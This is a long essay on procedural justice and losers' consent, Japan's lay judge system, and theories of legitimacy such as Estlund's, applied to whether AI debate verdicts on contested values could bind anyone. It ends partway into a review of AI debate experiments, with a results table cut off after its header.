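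Napier and Tyler (2008), in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?*, reanalyzed the data from Skitka's study and from another she did with Elizabeth Mullen. The second study concerned Elián González, a Cuban boy whom American federal agents took by force from his relatives in Miami in 2000 to return him to his father. Napier and Tyler found that people who had thought the procedures fair beforehand reacted better afterwards, even if the decision went against their convictions.

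Skitka and Mullen (2008), in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, replied that Napier and Tyler's reanalysis used fairness ratings made after the decision to explain whether people accepted it, when a cause has to come before its effect. In Skitka and Mullen's own analysis, ratings of the procedure made before the decision had little or no effect on whether people with strong convictions found the outcome fair or accepted it. They conceded that these earlier ratings sometimes predicted later ratings of the procedure.

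Their objection is a good one, because the Swedish experiments show that people revise their opinion of a procedure once they know who won. But Napier and Tyler also found weaknesses in the original data. Answers to Skitka's question about the fairness of the outcome were hard to distinguish from answers to her question about moral outrage. Even among people with no strong convictions, earlier views of the procedure were almost unrelated to later ratings of the outcome, so the question may have been incapable of detecting a fair-process effect. In the González data, ratings from before the raid did predict every later measure, and Napier and Tyler found no sign that a moral mandate changed this. However, only 17.3 percent of that sample held the conviction that González should stay in the United States, so a real difference between them and the others could easily have gone undetected.

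"Any means" is probably too strong, and the "often" in the title of Skitka and Mullen's reply is easier to defend. Procedure still seems to have some influence when convictions are at stake, but less than the outcome. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008) reach a similar judgment in their review, *Morality and justice*, and add that a morally wrong decision can damage an authority's legitimacy afterwards.

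The reaction can affect behavior as well as opinions. Mullen and Nadler (2008) had people read about a trial whose outcome supported, opposed or had nothing to do with their moral convictions. Those who read a verdict that violated their convictions were more likely to steal a pen the researchers had lent them. Strong convictions can also reduce trust in a court before it has made a decision. In a national survey of 727 Americans, people with stronger moral convictions about physician-assisted suicide had less trust in the Supreme Court to rule on it. More religious people had more trust in the Court, so religion alone does not explain this distrust.

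### Losing again and again

Political theorists often say that losers can accept defeat because they may win next time. An experiment in Ireland in early 2019 tested what happens when they lose again. The researchers asked 2,146 people to vote in three mock referendums, on shortening the wait for a divorce, lowering the voting age and removing a constitutional passage about women's life in the home. After each vote, they told people whether the majority had agreed with them. They invented the majorities so that they could assign every sequence of wins and losses at random.

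People who lost the first vote were 1.79 points less willing to accept the decision, on a scale from one to seven, than people who won it. Among people who lost the third vote, two earlier losses reduced acceptance about twice as much as one. Satisfaction with the use of referendums also dropped steadily, as did ratings of how fair the process was, even though every participant had voted under the same rules.

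Views of the political system were more robust. People who had lost once or twice did not differ reliably from people who had won every time, but satisfaction with democracy and trust in politics changed less favorably among people who had lost three times. The differences were small, at 0.26 points on an eleven-point scale for satisfaction and 0.70 points on a forty-point scale for trust. Satisfaction rose slightly even among people who had lost three times, but by less than among consistent winners.

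Losing in a survey has no real consequences, and the three results came within minutes, so real defeats could have stronger effects, or their effects could fade between votes. The design also cannot show that three losses are a threshold, because only the people who lost three times had never won, and a single win may be what keeps people's faith in the system. A fair procedure that always produces the same answer may eventually look rigged to a minority with settled views on a value question, such as people who reject any ranking of patients by age.

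### After the decision

Authorities and politicians can still influence the losers after a decision is announced. In an experiment on concessions, some people who had received an unfavorable decision read a message from a politician who accepted defeat. A general message about being a good loser raised their rating of the decision's fairness from 3.74 to 4.09 and their willingness to accept it from 3.52 to 3.81. A message about the specific decision had somewhat smaller effects, and the effect on acceptance was borderline. A message in which the politician only lamented the result made no difference.

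The general message seemed to have less effect on people who cared more about the issue. It raised fairness ratings by 0.44 among those who thought the issue least important and by 0.25 among those who thought it most important, and the second increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates overlap, so the decline is uncertain, but it fits the evidence on moral conviction. Opponents may also listen to someone from their own side when they would not listen to the winners or the judge.

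de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022), in *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, studied what the authority itself can do. In two survey experiments with large samples of Swedish adults, they used school closures to test four things: how officials announce a decision, how they explain it, whether people can respond to it, and whether officials take steps to soften its effects. They found that arrangements of this kind can make a decision seem more legitimate, and that this does not depend on how the authority reached it. A council that handled the run-up badly may therefore still recover some goodwill.

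Softening the effects differs from the other three because it changes what people get. Parents who receive a free bus to the new school lose less than parents who do not. Some of the apparent benefit of a good procedure may therefore come from a better outcome.

Deliberating with opponents may also help people accept decisions they oppose. *Losers' consent in a deliberative assembly*, by Blais, Daoust and colleagues, examined whether the losing members of a citizens' assembly of about 100 people, held in June 2023, accepted its decision. They did, according to the National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome*. But people who agree to join an assembly may be unusually willing to compromise, and the many citizens who stay at home do not take part in the discussion.

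Unlike a chance to comment, an appeal or a scheduled review can reverse the decision. It would correct mistakes, which Tyler's respondents in 1988 considered one sign of a fair authority, and it would give people who lost a realistic prospect of winning later. The Swedish experiments on school closures did not test a power to reverse the decision, so its effect on losers can only be inferred. Folger's frustration effect suggests that if the hospital invited objections to its rule every year and never changed it, the reviews could leave opponents angrier than a final decision would have.

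## Did Japan's lay judges raise public confidence in criminal verdicts?

An authority that wants people to accept its decisions can also let some of them help make those decisions. Japan has done this in its most serious criminal trials since May 2009, when the lay judge (*saiban-in*) system began. Citizens chosen by lot join professional judges in deciding guilt and setting the sentence. The Japanese parliament passed the law in 2004 to improve public understanding of the courts and confidence in them, so it is fair to judge the system by whether confidence rose.

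Nearly everyone who serves as a lay judge calls it a good experience. The wider public's impressions improved somewhat in the early years but have since stayed flat or slipped a little. The effect on defendants is mostly unknown.

### How the panel votes

A panel normally has three professional judges and six lay judges. A lottery picks the lay judges from voters aged 18 or over, with some exceptions such as lawyers. Panels hear charges that can bring a death or life sentence, and cases in which a deliberate crime killed someone. Defendants in these cases cannot ask for professional judges alone. The Japanese courts' statistical bulletin, *On the Implementation of Lay Judge Trials*, lists 20,167 defendants up to the end of 2025, counting some more than once. Almost half faced charges of robbery causing injury or of murder, including attempts.

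Each of the nine members has one vote and a majority decides, but a majority against the defendant must include at least one professional judge and one lay judge. Six lay judges therefore cannot convict if all three professionals vote to acquit, and the professionals need at least two lay judges to reach the five votes for a conviction. If no sentence has a majority, the votes for the harshest one count towards the next harshest until a majority forms. For example, if four members want twelve years, three want ten and two want eight, the four votes for twelve years count towards ten, and the sentence is ten years.

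### From the file to the courtroom

Prosecution and defense argued opposing cases in Japanese trials long before 2009, but judges relied heavily on written statements. The Osaka Voluntary Action Center's *Let's All Think About the Lay Judge System* records a public meeting in November 2025 where the Osaka judge Yamada Hirofumi said that trials by professionals had become so detailed that people called them "precision justice". Lay judges can't spend weeks reading a file, so the courts wanted shorter trials that focused on the central issues, with the evidence presented in open court. *The Current State and Challenges of Criminal Trials* (2019), a briefing paper for senior judges, described the system as running fairly smoothly after ten years but raised the question of how far trials met these ideals.

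According to the bulletin, the average number of witnesses per case rose from 2.1 in 2010 to 3.1 in 2018, then fell to 2.7 in 2025. Some lay judges would have liked more live testimony. In the courts' *Exchange of Views with Former Lay Judges* (2026), one recalled that the victim's written statement contradicted the defendant's testimony and that neither side pursued the contradiction. This lay judge wished they could have questioned the victim directly. Among the written comments from fiscal 2023 in the courts' *Classified Free-Text Responses*, 60 complained that prosecutors were hard to hear and 28 that their arguments were hard to follow. Several thousand people served that year, so these may be a small minority.

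Pretrial preparation has lengthened much more than the trial itself. Before the lay judges arrive, the judges and lawyers hold sessions to settle what is in dispute and which evidence the court will hear. This stage lasted 7.0 months on average in 2012 and 11.6 months in 2025, while the number of trial sessions rose only from 4.5 to 5.3. Court presidents discussed the delay in June 2025, according to the Supreme Court's *Summary of the Meeting of Court Presidents* (2025). Longer preparation delays verdicts, and it also means that judges and lawyers do much of the work of shaping a case before any citizen joins.

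### The people who served

The courts had appointed 101,341 lay judges and 34,444 alternates by the end of 2025. Alternates who became lay judges count in both totals. A court leaflet, *We Bring You Their Voices*, compares how they felt before and after serving. Beforehand, 37.1 percent wanted to serve and 41.7 percent had little or no desire to. Afterwards, 97.6 percent called it a good or very good experience. A later leaflet gives a figure of 97.4 percent for fiscal 2025.

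These figures cannot be the result of enthusiasts volunteering, because so many of those who served had been reluctant. But the most reluctant people probably never reached the courtroom. The courts excused 67.6 percent of candidates in 2025, up from 53.1 percent in 2009. Of those the courts still expected, 67.1 percent came to the selection hearing, down from 83.9 percent in 2009. In all, 22 of every 100 candidates turned up in 2025.

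Not all of this is avoidance. The attendance figure counts people as absent even if the summons never reached them, and many excuses are hard to dispute. According to the courts' *Questionnaire Responses*, about 49,000 of the 198,500 people on the 2025 candidate list claimed a standard legal excuse. Of those, 72.4 percent were aged 70 or over and another 22.6 percent were seriously ill or injured.

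Lay judges can also have a good experience without gaining confidence in verdicts. Some former lay judges do say that serving changed their view of the courts, including one at a June 2025 meeting who now goes to watch trials. An alternate said at an October 2025 meeting that they had leaned towards the feelings of the victim's family, but learned in the discussions to look at the case from the opposing side as well.

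Another account suggests how much lay judges may depend on the professionals. In a case about a defendant's sanity, two psychiatrists disagreed over whether he had dissociative identity disorder. According to notes of a September 2025 meeting, one lay judge felt confused until the professional judge suggested looking at how continuous or how different the personalities were. This helped, but whoever frames the question has some influence over the answer. The courts chose which comments to publish, so they may not be typical.

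### The people they tried

Japan's regular surveys cover lay judges, alternates, candidates and the public, but not defendants, so the court figures include nothing comparable to the interviews with Dutch defendants described earlier. Appeals are the nearest measure of whether defendants accept a verdict. From 2009 to 2025, 37.4 percent of verdicts led to an appeal. The rate was 20.6 percent for arson of an occupied building, 53.3 percent for stimulant offences and 66.0 percent for robbery in which someone died.

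These rates are poor evidence about fairness. Someone with a life sentence has a strong reason to appeal, however well the panel listened, and prosecutors can appeal too. The bulletin also starts in 2009, so it has no rate for the same crimes when judges decided alone.

The same gap makes it hard to judge changes in sentencing from the bulletin. The bulletin records 17,349 convictions and 176 acquittals, an acquittal rate of about one percent. A third of the acquittals were in stimulant cases. Panels passed 48 death sentences and 328 life sentences. They suspended 3,064 sentences and put 1,645 of those defendants on probation.

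A 2012 Supreme Court review found that the early panels were harsher in some ways and more lenient in others than judges sitting without citizens. Prison terms tended to be longer for some crimes, including sexual assaults that caused injury. But the panels also suspended more sentences for homicide and arson, and ordered probation more often. The review covered only the first three years, and the mix of cases could have changed between the periods it compared.

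Only professional judges hear appeals, and the Supreme Court has limited when they may overturn a trial court's findings of fact. In one case, a lay panel acquitted a man who had flown into Narita airport with stimulants hidden in cans of chocolates, because he might not have known about the drugs. The Tokyo High Court convicted him. In February 2012 the Supreme Court restored the acquittal and held that an appeal court must show specifically why the trial court's view of the facts was unreasonable. This gives lay panels' verdicts only limited protection, since the Supreme Court later upheld the reversal of some other acquittals in smuggling cases.

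The Supreme Court has been less deferential to lay judges about punishment. An Osaka panel sentenced two parents to fifteen years each for the death of their small daughter, although the prosecutors had asked for ten. In July 2014 the Supreme Court reduced the sentences to ten and eight years because the panel had not adequately explained why they were so far from the sentences in similar cases.

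The ruling is easy to defend as fair to defendants, because a sentence should not depend too much on which lay judges were drawn by lottery. But deciding how much punishment a crime deserves depends more on values than deciding whether a man knew what was in a can. Lay judges therefore have the least final say on sentencing, even though their values should count most there.

### The people who watched

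The best evidence on public attitudes comes from the Supreme Court's *Survey of Attitudes to the Operation of the Lay Judge System* (2026). Interviewers questioned a random sample of 2,000 adults in January and February 2026, and the 1,934 who knew enough about the system to answer further questions rated statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Until fiscal 2019, interviewers asked whether trials had improved, for instance whether they had become more trustworthy. Since fiscal 2020 they have asked what trials are like now, so scores from the two periods are not comparable.

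| Statement about trials | 2013 | 2019 | 2020 (new wording) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and neutral | 3.35 | 3.23 | 3.41 | 3.42 |
| Trustworthy | 3.35 | 3.23 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Results reflect the public's sense of things | 3.61 | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.26 |
| Results are convincing | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.03 |
| Easy to understand | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| Quick | 3.10 | 2.84 | 2.79 | 2.70 |

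The years are fiscal years, so the interviews of early 2026 count as 2025.

The early surveys are the strongest sign of a gain. In fiscal 2013, 40.7 percent of respondents agreed that trials had become more trustworthy and 12.1 percent disagreed. By fiscal 2019 the gap had narrowed, with 35.5 percent agreeing and 16.0 percent disagreeing. These answers also reflect people's impressions of change, which they may form because they have heard that a reform took place.

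Since 2020 the ratings of fairness and trustworthiness have hardly changed. Most of the other changes are too small to mean much, since the fairness score fell by 0.19 between fiscal 2018 and 2019 even though the wording stayed the same. The low rating for speed fits the longer wait for a trial.

People are also more willing to trust the courts than to endorse their results. In the latest survey, 45.3 percent called trials trustworthy, but only 23.2 percent found the results convincing (*nattoku*, which also suggests acceptance). On the question about results, 58.1 percent chose the middle answer, which is reasonable for someone who has never followed a case closely.

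Few members of the public have direct experience of the system, and the enthusiasm of those who served has little chance to spread. Only about one Japanese adult in 800 has been a lay judge. When interviewers asked people where their impressions of the system came from, 73.3 percent named television news, 11.2 percent named conversations with family, friends or acquaintances, and 1.4 percent had been involved in a trial. Lay judges must keep the panel's deliberations secret for life, though they may talk about what happened in open court and how they felt about serving. Only 19.0 percent of the public knew that they may discuss these things, and 8.9 percent knew that about 97 percent of former lay judges were glad to have served.

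More publicity might help, but perhaps not much. Knowing that a stranger enjoyed being a lay judge is not a strong reason to think the stranger reached the right verdict. If the findings of the Swedish experiments on referendums also apply to trials, having citizens on the bench would do little to help people accept a sentence they consider much too light.

### What else changed

Japan made other reforms at about this time, any of which could have affected confidence in verdicts. The courts began to use the new pretrial procedure in 2005, and victims gained the right to take part in trials in December 2008. On the day the lay judge system began, the state started paying for lawyers for many more suspects who were not yet charged. The lay judge system started everywhere at once, so no region kept the old trials as a comparison. Professional judges still try lesser crimes alone, but those crimes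 differ too much to provide a comparison.

Even with a good comparison, Japan would offer little evidence on whether adversarial argument makes verdicts more acceptable, because the prosecution and defense already argued against each other before 2009. The reform changed how they presented their cases, but mainly it gave some citizens a share of decision control. Japan does show that people who help to judge usually value the experience, even if they had not wanted to serve. If a hospital drew six citizens by lot to sit with its doctors and write the rule for intensive-care beds, the six would probably be glad they took part, but Japan gives little reason to expect the same of citizens who weren't chosen.

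Researchers could properly measure the effect of serving, because the courts choose lay judges partly by lottery. In 2025 about 19,000 people reached the last stage of selection. Lawyers rejected some of them without giving a reason, and the courts drew about 6,300 lay judges and alternates at random from the rest. A year later, researchers could ask both the people drawn and those not drawn in the lottery how much they trust criminal verdicts. Because only chance separated the two groups, any reliable difference would be the effect of serving, at least for people willing to turn up.

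Measuring the effect on onlookers would take a different experiment. Researchers could give people the same news story about a trial, tell half that professional judges decided the case alone and half that citizens sat on the panel, and compare how the two groups react to a verdict they dislike.

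## What could make a verdict on contested values binding in principle?

A survey can show whether people trust their criminal courts, but not whether the courts have a right to be obeyed. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) distinguishes authority from legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to create duties by issuing commands. Legitimacy, in his narrow sense, means that the process behind a command makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce it. Suppose a hospital gives its one intensive-care bed to the younger of two patients. If the decision has authority, the older patient's family has a duty not to interfere. If it is legitimate, the hospital may have its guards stop them if they do. Normative legitimacy, meaning the moral right to settle a matter, covers both.

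Knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to decide for others. Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than the doctor's skill. Likewise, even if an AI debate always found the right answer, its accuracy alone would not oblige people to obey its verdicts. The harder question is whether a debate could oblige people to obey without being accurate.

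### A cake, a trial and a gamble

Rawls classified procedures by whether there is an independent standard for the right result, and whether any procedure is sure to meet it. When two people share a cake, the standard is equal shares, and having one cut and the other choose meets it. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. His example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial, where the right result is to convict the guilty and nobody else, but no set of rules guarantees it. A fair gamble has no independent standard for the right result. Whatever the players end up with is fair as long as they followed the rules, and Rawls called this pure procedural justice.

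In the pure case, the result must actually come from the procedure. Estlund imagines staking his watch on a coin toss against an uncle who means to take the watch regardless. Estlund loses, and the uncle takes the watch without checking the result. The uncle has what the bet would have given him, but the bet does not make his having it fair. Likewise, if the hospital had already chosen the younger patient, a debate that happened to come out in her favor would do nothing to justify the choice.

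The question of how much age should count does not fit well with either the trial or the gamble. If it has a right answer, the hospital is like a court, except that people at a criminal trial agree on what they are trying to find out. If it has no right answer, the hospital is like a casino, and only the fairness of the procedure matters. The two families may also disagree about whether there is a right answer.

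### An equal say or a coin toss

Pure proceduralists hold that a fair procedure is enough to make a political decision legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano among the philosophers who defend this view because people have no shared standard for judging outcomes. People who live together need common rules, but if they will always disagree about which rules are good, any standard for judging the result takes a side. Only a fair way of deciding can then justify the result to the losers. Christiano adds that only democracy publicly treats people as equals.

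This view of contested values is attractive because nobody has to claim better judgment than anyone else, and someone who loses a vote can see that her opinion counted as much as a winner's. It also holds when voters are ignorant or selfish, since a vote among them can still be fair.

Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair. Everyone has the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero, and a coin toss is much cheaper than an election. If fairness were the whole value of democracy, a country could keep its campaigns and toss a coin instead of voting. Nearly everyone would reject this, and Estlund explains this by saying that we expect people's views to be at least somewhat more intelligent than a random choice.

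He supports the objection with an account of when people turn to fairness. Suppose a group is deciding whether to hike across an island. If everyone agrees that the hike is a good idea, they go. If they disagree but all recognize one member as the expert, they ask her. If they have no expert, they may still agree to send scouts. They need a procedure whose sole merit is fairness only when they have no agreed way to find a good answer. A purely fair procedure would ignore everything about the people involved, including their votes. Majority rule counts votes, so its defenders must already accept a standard for outcomes, namely that outcomes should follow what more people want.

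Pure proceduralists can reply that a coin flip is fair in the wrong way, because it treats people equally only by disregarding everyone's judgment, while people who vote together show each other that they take one another's judgments into account. This seems to me a good defense of voting, though proceduralists who offer it concede that fairness in Estlund's thin sense is not enough. It also makes a decision's binding force depend on the participation of the people it binds.

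Tossing a coin is less absurd for allocating one hospital bed than for setting a general rule. Estlund notes that people often toss a coin to settle a dispute, and if two patients have equally strong claims, neither could complain that a lottery treated them as less important. But letting a coin decide how much age counts for every future patient would ignore what everyone thinks. A debate over one bed therefore has to do better than a lottery that both families might accept, while a debate over the rule has to do better than a vote.

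### Verdicts that bind when they are wrong

Estlund's alternative is epistemic proceduralism, which he models on the jury. Within limits, a jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong. If a jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbors have a duty not to punish him themselves, and if it convicts an innocent man, the jailer has a duty not to let him out. But Estlund thinks these duties would disappear if juries decided at random. Verdicts bind partly because testimony, cross-examination and deliberation tend to lead to the truth.

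Estlund's view differs from what he calls a correctness theory, on which a decision is legitimate only if it is right. Rousseau held such a theory, and expected a citizen who lost a properly conducted vote to conclude that he had been mistaken. Estlund asks the loser only to comply, and she may still believe that the majority was wrong. That suits contested values, because the older patient's family could have a duty to comply with the decision without changing their minds about age.

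For Estlund, a procedure must do better than chance, and every "qualified" point of view must be able to accept that it does. Qualified views include many mistaken ones but exclude those of people who are, for example, vicious or convinced that their race should rule others. Among the procedures that meet both conditions, the one used should be the best or close to it. Estlund gives no general test for who is qualified, which leaves a gap for questions of value. Someone who thinks that ranking patients by age is as bad as ranking them by race might call the other side's view disqualified, and the dispute would start again over who is qualified.

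To explain why anyone would owe obedience to such a procedure, Estlund imagines Prejuria, a community with no criminal courts. Neighbors who suspect a shopkeeper of burning down a rival's store have made it unsafe for her to leave her house. In one version, the church fathers meet and announce punishments. In another, a private group starts holding trials before six citizens drawn at random. Estlund argues that the juries would have authority and the church fathers would not, even if the church fathers judged more accurately. No qualified person could deny that the juries do better than no system at all, but many could doubt the wisdom of a few men who share one religion.

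Nobody in Prejuria has agreed to obey the juries, but Estlund argues that "normative consent" can bind people anyway. In his view, if a person would be wrong to refuse an authority when asked to accept it, her refusal has no effect and the authority still binds her. John Simmons argues that only actual consent can give a particular state a right to obedience, and that hypothetical agreement shows at most that an institution is a good thing to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this objection presumably applies to normative consent too. If Simmons is right, neither a human tribunal nor an AI debate can bind a family that never agreed to it.

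Even in Estlund's view, some mistaken decisions are not binding. A law that took the vote away from a minority would have no authority, however democratically it was passed, and neither would a law that punished any crime by boiling in oil.

### How much a majority adds

A well-known argument for the accuracy of majorities is the jury theorem, which Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 51 percent chance of being right. On average 510 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of

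√(1,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 15.8

If 1,000 voters each have a 51 percent chance of being right, they will cast 510 correct votes on average, only nine more than a majority needs. Ordinary luck can easily erase that margin, so the chance of a correct majority is about 73 percent, which is well short of the "almost certain" that Estlund claims for such a group. With 10,000 voters the chance rises to about 98 percent. But if each voter has only a 49 percent chance of being right, 10,000 voters will produce a correct majority only about 2 percent of the time.

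Estlund does not rest his theory on the theorem, partly because people can easily do worse than chance. Where most voters share a racist or sexist outlook, they will tend to be wrong together on questions of race or sex. The theorem also covers only a choice between two answers, and the best answer may be neither.

Both problems would affect a panel that judges an AI debate. The theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, but a misleading argument that fools one judge is likely to fool others who heard it, so a hundred judges of one debate may be little more accurate than ten. Whoever chooses the two answers for the debaters to defend also determines much of the outcome before the panel votes.

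### Two other sources of authority

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, agrees with Estlund that more than an equal vote matters, but does not measure decisions against an independent standard. She considers a democratic decision legitimate if the process behind it was fair both politically and epistemically. An epistemically fair process, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is inclusive and exposes the factual and moral claims behind a proposal to criticism. Nobody's claims get unearned privilege. If the hospital's committee heard from doctors but dismissed what disabled patients said about living with a poor prognosis, its rule would be defective even if it happened to be the best one.

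Under Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis", an authority is justified if a person will probably act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by using her own judgment. For example, a patient has reasons to get well and avoid poisoning herself, and she serves them better by taking the dose a pharmacist prescribes than by working it out herself. The pharmacist's directive replaces her own weighing of those reasons. Because the comparison is with her own judgment, the same authority could be justified over a careless person but not over a careful one.

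### A debate that adds no accuracy

"No accuracy gain" can mean that the judge's verdicts are no better than chance, or only that they are no better than those the same judge would reach without the debate. It can also mean that no one has shown a gain, though one may exist. The theories give different answers in these cases.

| Theory | The debate adds no accuracy | The debate may add accuracy, but nobody has shown it |
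|---|---|---|
| Pure proceduralism | The verdict can bind if the people affected had an equal say | The same |
| Epistemic proceduralism | The verdict cannot bind if it is no better than chance, but can if the judge is better than chance anyway | The verdict can bind only if no qualified person could deny that the procedure is better than chance |
| Peter's 2008 view | The verdict can bind if the process was politically and epistemically fair | The same |
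| Raz's view | The verdict binds only people who would do worse by their own judgment | The verdict binds if the gain is real, though nobody may be able to tell |

Under epistemic proceduralism, a debate that does not improve a competent judge's decision leaves the verdict's authority unchanged. That authority would come from the judge, and the hospital could skip the debate.

An unproven gain in accuracy is a bigger problem on Estlund's theory than on Raz's. Estlund grants that some people may know better than others what justice requires, but denies them authority because qualified people can disagree about who they are. The same reasoning applies to a debate that is accurate but can't be seen to be. The accuracy of a debate may not have to be proved by experiment, though. Nobody has measured how often juries are right about real crimes, and Estlund relies on features of a trial that anyone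 can see, such as evidence, opposing advocates and collective deliberation. A defender of AI debate could point to similar features, but the argument is weaker for values. It is easy to see how a witness to the fire could help a jury find out who set it, but much less clear that the better view about age will usually win a contest between two persuasive machines. A reasonable person can doubt that it will, and on Estlund's theory that is enough to block the debate's claim to authority.

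Raz's theory leaves a little more room for a binding verdict. Staff on a busy ward have good reason to treat similar patients alike, and they will do this better under one rule than if each nurse follows her own conscience. A verdict could therefore have some authority over the staff even if it were no better than other reasonable rules. But any clear rule would do, even one chosen by coin toss, so this authority would not depend on the debate. Nor would it extend to the family, because their reasons concern their relative and not the smooth running of the ward.

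The best case for a debate that doesn't make decisions more accurate is that it helps people see the reasons on each side. Estlund considers the example of a high school prom committee. The school might let the students discuss and decide, even if their choices turn out no better, because they learn to understand the reasons for and against each option. He accepts that this has value but doubts that it can support the laws of a whole society. People can appreciate the reasons without taking part in the decision, and a procedure can have many other pleasant qualities, such as being fun.

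Peter's view fares better than the prom example. She is concerned that people who know something relevant may have no chance to challenge a claim that affects them. The problem is that this wrongs them, not that they miss a lesson. Her 2008 theory is probably the most favorable to AI debate, since the purpose of a debate is to criticize opposing claims. But in her later book, *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, legitimacy also depends on how decision-makers respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do. A government can fall short of this by failing to protect its people from climate change. On this view, an open and critical debate could still produce an illegitimate rule if the judge ignored good evidence about who would survive.

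Such a debate can also be less fair than a coin toss. A coin toss favors neither side, but a judge who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones will be swayed by something else, such as a confident tone or a familiar prejudice. If one side's debater is better at exploiting these, the procedure is biased as well as inaccurate, and the hospital would have done better to draw lots.

### If there is no right answer

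Estlund uses a deliberately minimal idea of moral truth to explain how answers to questions of value can be accurate. On this idea, if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that sex discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks that some things are right and others wrong accepts truth in this sense. Even philosophers who think moral statements express attitudes rather than beliefs can accept it, because they also condemn some things and approve of others.

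Political nihilism, as Estlund calls it, removes accuracy by denying that any standard exists for judging political decisions. He thinks its implications are too hard to accept. Civil rights campaigners believed they were asking for better laws, not just different ones, and a nihilist has to say they were confused. Nihilism would also make an AI debate rather pointless. Each debater tries to show that its answer is better, and if no answer can be better, the judge is only comparing performances. A consistent nihilist should therefore prefer a vote or a lottery.

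Disagreement about values raises the question of which standard to use, though it does not show that nihilism is right. Estlund answers that the standard can be a working conception of justice that all qualified people accept for public purposes, even if it is not the full truth about justice. In the hospital, almost everyone would agree that the bed should not go to the patient whose family donates the most, and that it is better to save one patient than neither.

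Such agreements would allow a partial test, because Estlund's definition of "better than chance" has two parts. A procedure should be more likely to adopt a rule if justice requires it, and the rules it adopts should be permissible more often than rules in general. It passes if it beats chance on one part and does no worse on the other. Researchers could ask whether judges who hear a debate reject more of the rules that everyone considers unacceptable, such as one that favors donors. A debate could pass this test without settling how much age should count. The result would be weak evidence of how well debate handles that question, since it is easier to argue against a rule everyone recognizes as bad than against one that divides reasonable people.

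Estlund accepts that mere fairness might be the best principle left if no working conception is acceptable to everyone and no procedure can credibly be said to do better than chance. But fairness would then not favor democracy, he adds, because a random choice is just as fair. His own theory is therefore open to the objection that a coin flip would do as well as a vote when values are most contested. Pure proceduralists can answer this objection if they have shown why an equal say matters more than an equal chance.

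### Who argues and who decides

The theories that could give a debate authority even if it doesn't improve accuracy require the right people to take part. For Waldron or Christiano, the people bound by the rule must have an equal say in the decision, so a debate between two AI systems before a judge the hospital picked would not be enough. The debate could inform a vote among the people the hospital serves, but the authority would come from the vote. A panel drawn by lot is a compromise, since everyone has an equal chance of serving but only a few have a say.

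Estlund's theory also restricts the choice of judge. A judge whom the hospital or an AI company appointed for superior wisdom faces the same objection as the church fathers, that qualified people can doubt that wisdom. An AI model acting as judge faces it too. Six citizens drawn at random avoid this objection, though their verdicts would still have to be better than chance.

Irving and colleagues propose letting a second model predict the human judge's verdicts, which raises a further difficulty. Estlund asks whether a government could skip elections if it could read everyone's preferences accurately. He compares this to a friend who knows that you would like a dinner invitation and gives you one, although you have told him never to invite you for that reason. The friend gives you what you want by acting on his own guess and ignoring what you said. A model that correctly predicted how citizens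 would vote on the rule for beds would likewise give them the outcome they wanted without letting them decide it, and qualified people could disagree about how good its guesses were. Prediction may be good enough for training a system, but a theory that relies on an equal say requires people to cast the votes.

Peter's conditions also apply to the earlier stages. If one company trained both debaters on similar material, some objections might never come up, and the judge would not notice they were missing. Her standard would require giving the people affected a chance to propose answers for debate, add testimony and criticize what the debaters say.

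Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses legitimacy as public recognition rather than moral right, but one of his distinctions is useful for both. He argues that technology companies that copy courts, with written rules, appeals and independent reviewers, can improve how they use their power without showing why they should have it. Similarly, an AI company could run scrupulously fair debates about hospital beds without showing why it should have the power to settle them.

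Consent could make a verdict binding in a single dispute. Two families who freely agreed to let a debate decide would be bound by the verdict, accurate or not, much as gamblers are bound by a bet. But consent under duress has no moral force, as Estlund illustrates with someone who hands over his car under threat of death. A family that must sign or lose its chance of the bed has little freedom to refuse, even though the hospital would not be threatening anyone.

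A legislature is a better source for a general rule. If elected representatives chose AI debate to allocate beds, its verdicts could bind through the legislature's authority, as a tribunal's decisions do. That authority would come from voters, who could also abolish the procedure. On Estlund's theory, the verdicts could bind even if choosing debate was a mistake, because mistaken laws also bind within limits.

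## What have experiments on AI debate measured?

Most experiments on AI debate measure how often the judge picks a known right answer, so they bear on Estlund's question of whether a procedure beats chance. Researchers have held far fewer debates about values.

Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal listed, as future work, experiments on whether debate works when human judges are biased about a moral question. They thought researchers could start these experiments before AI systems were able to hold a conversation. They also worried that a judge who already believed a false statement might keep believing it whatever the opponent said. One remedy they suggested was to let several judges vote. Later experiments have tested whether judges hold on to false beliefs and whether voting helps, but on questions of fact.

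### Judges who start out wrong

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue about stories the judge had not read in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, right or wrong. In the 2024 experiments with AI debaters, as summarized in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not help consistently otherwise.

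Neither line of work studied judges who already had an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered before and after either a three-round debate between two AI systems or a consultancy with one, and could question the systems in both formats. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

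| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
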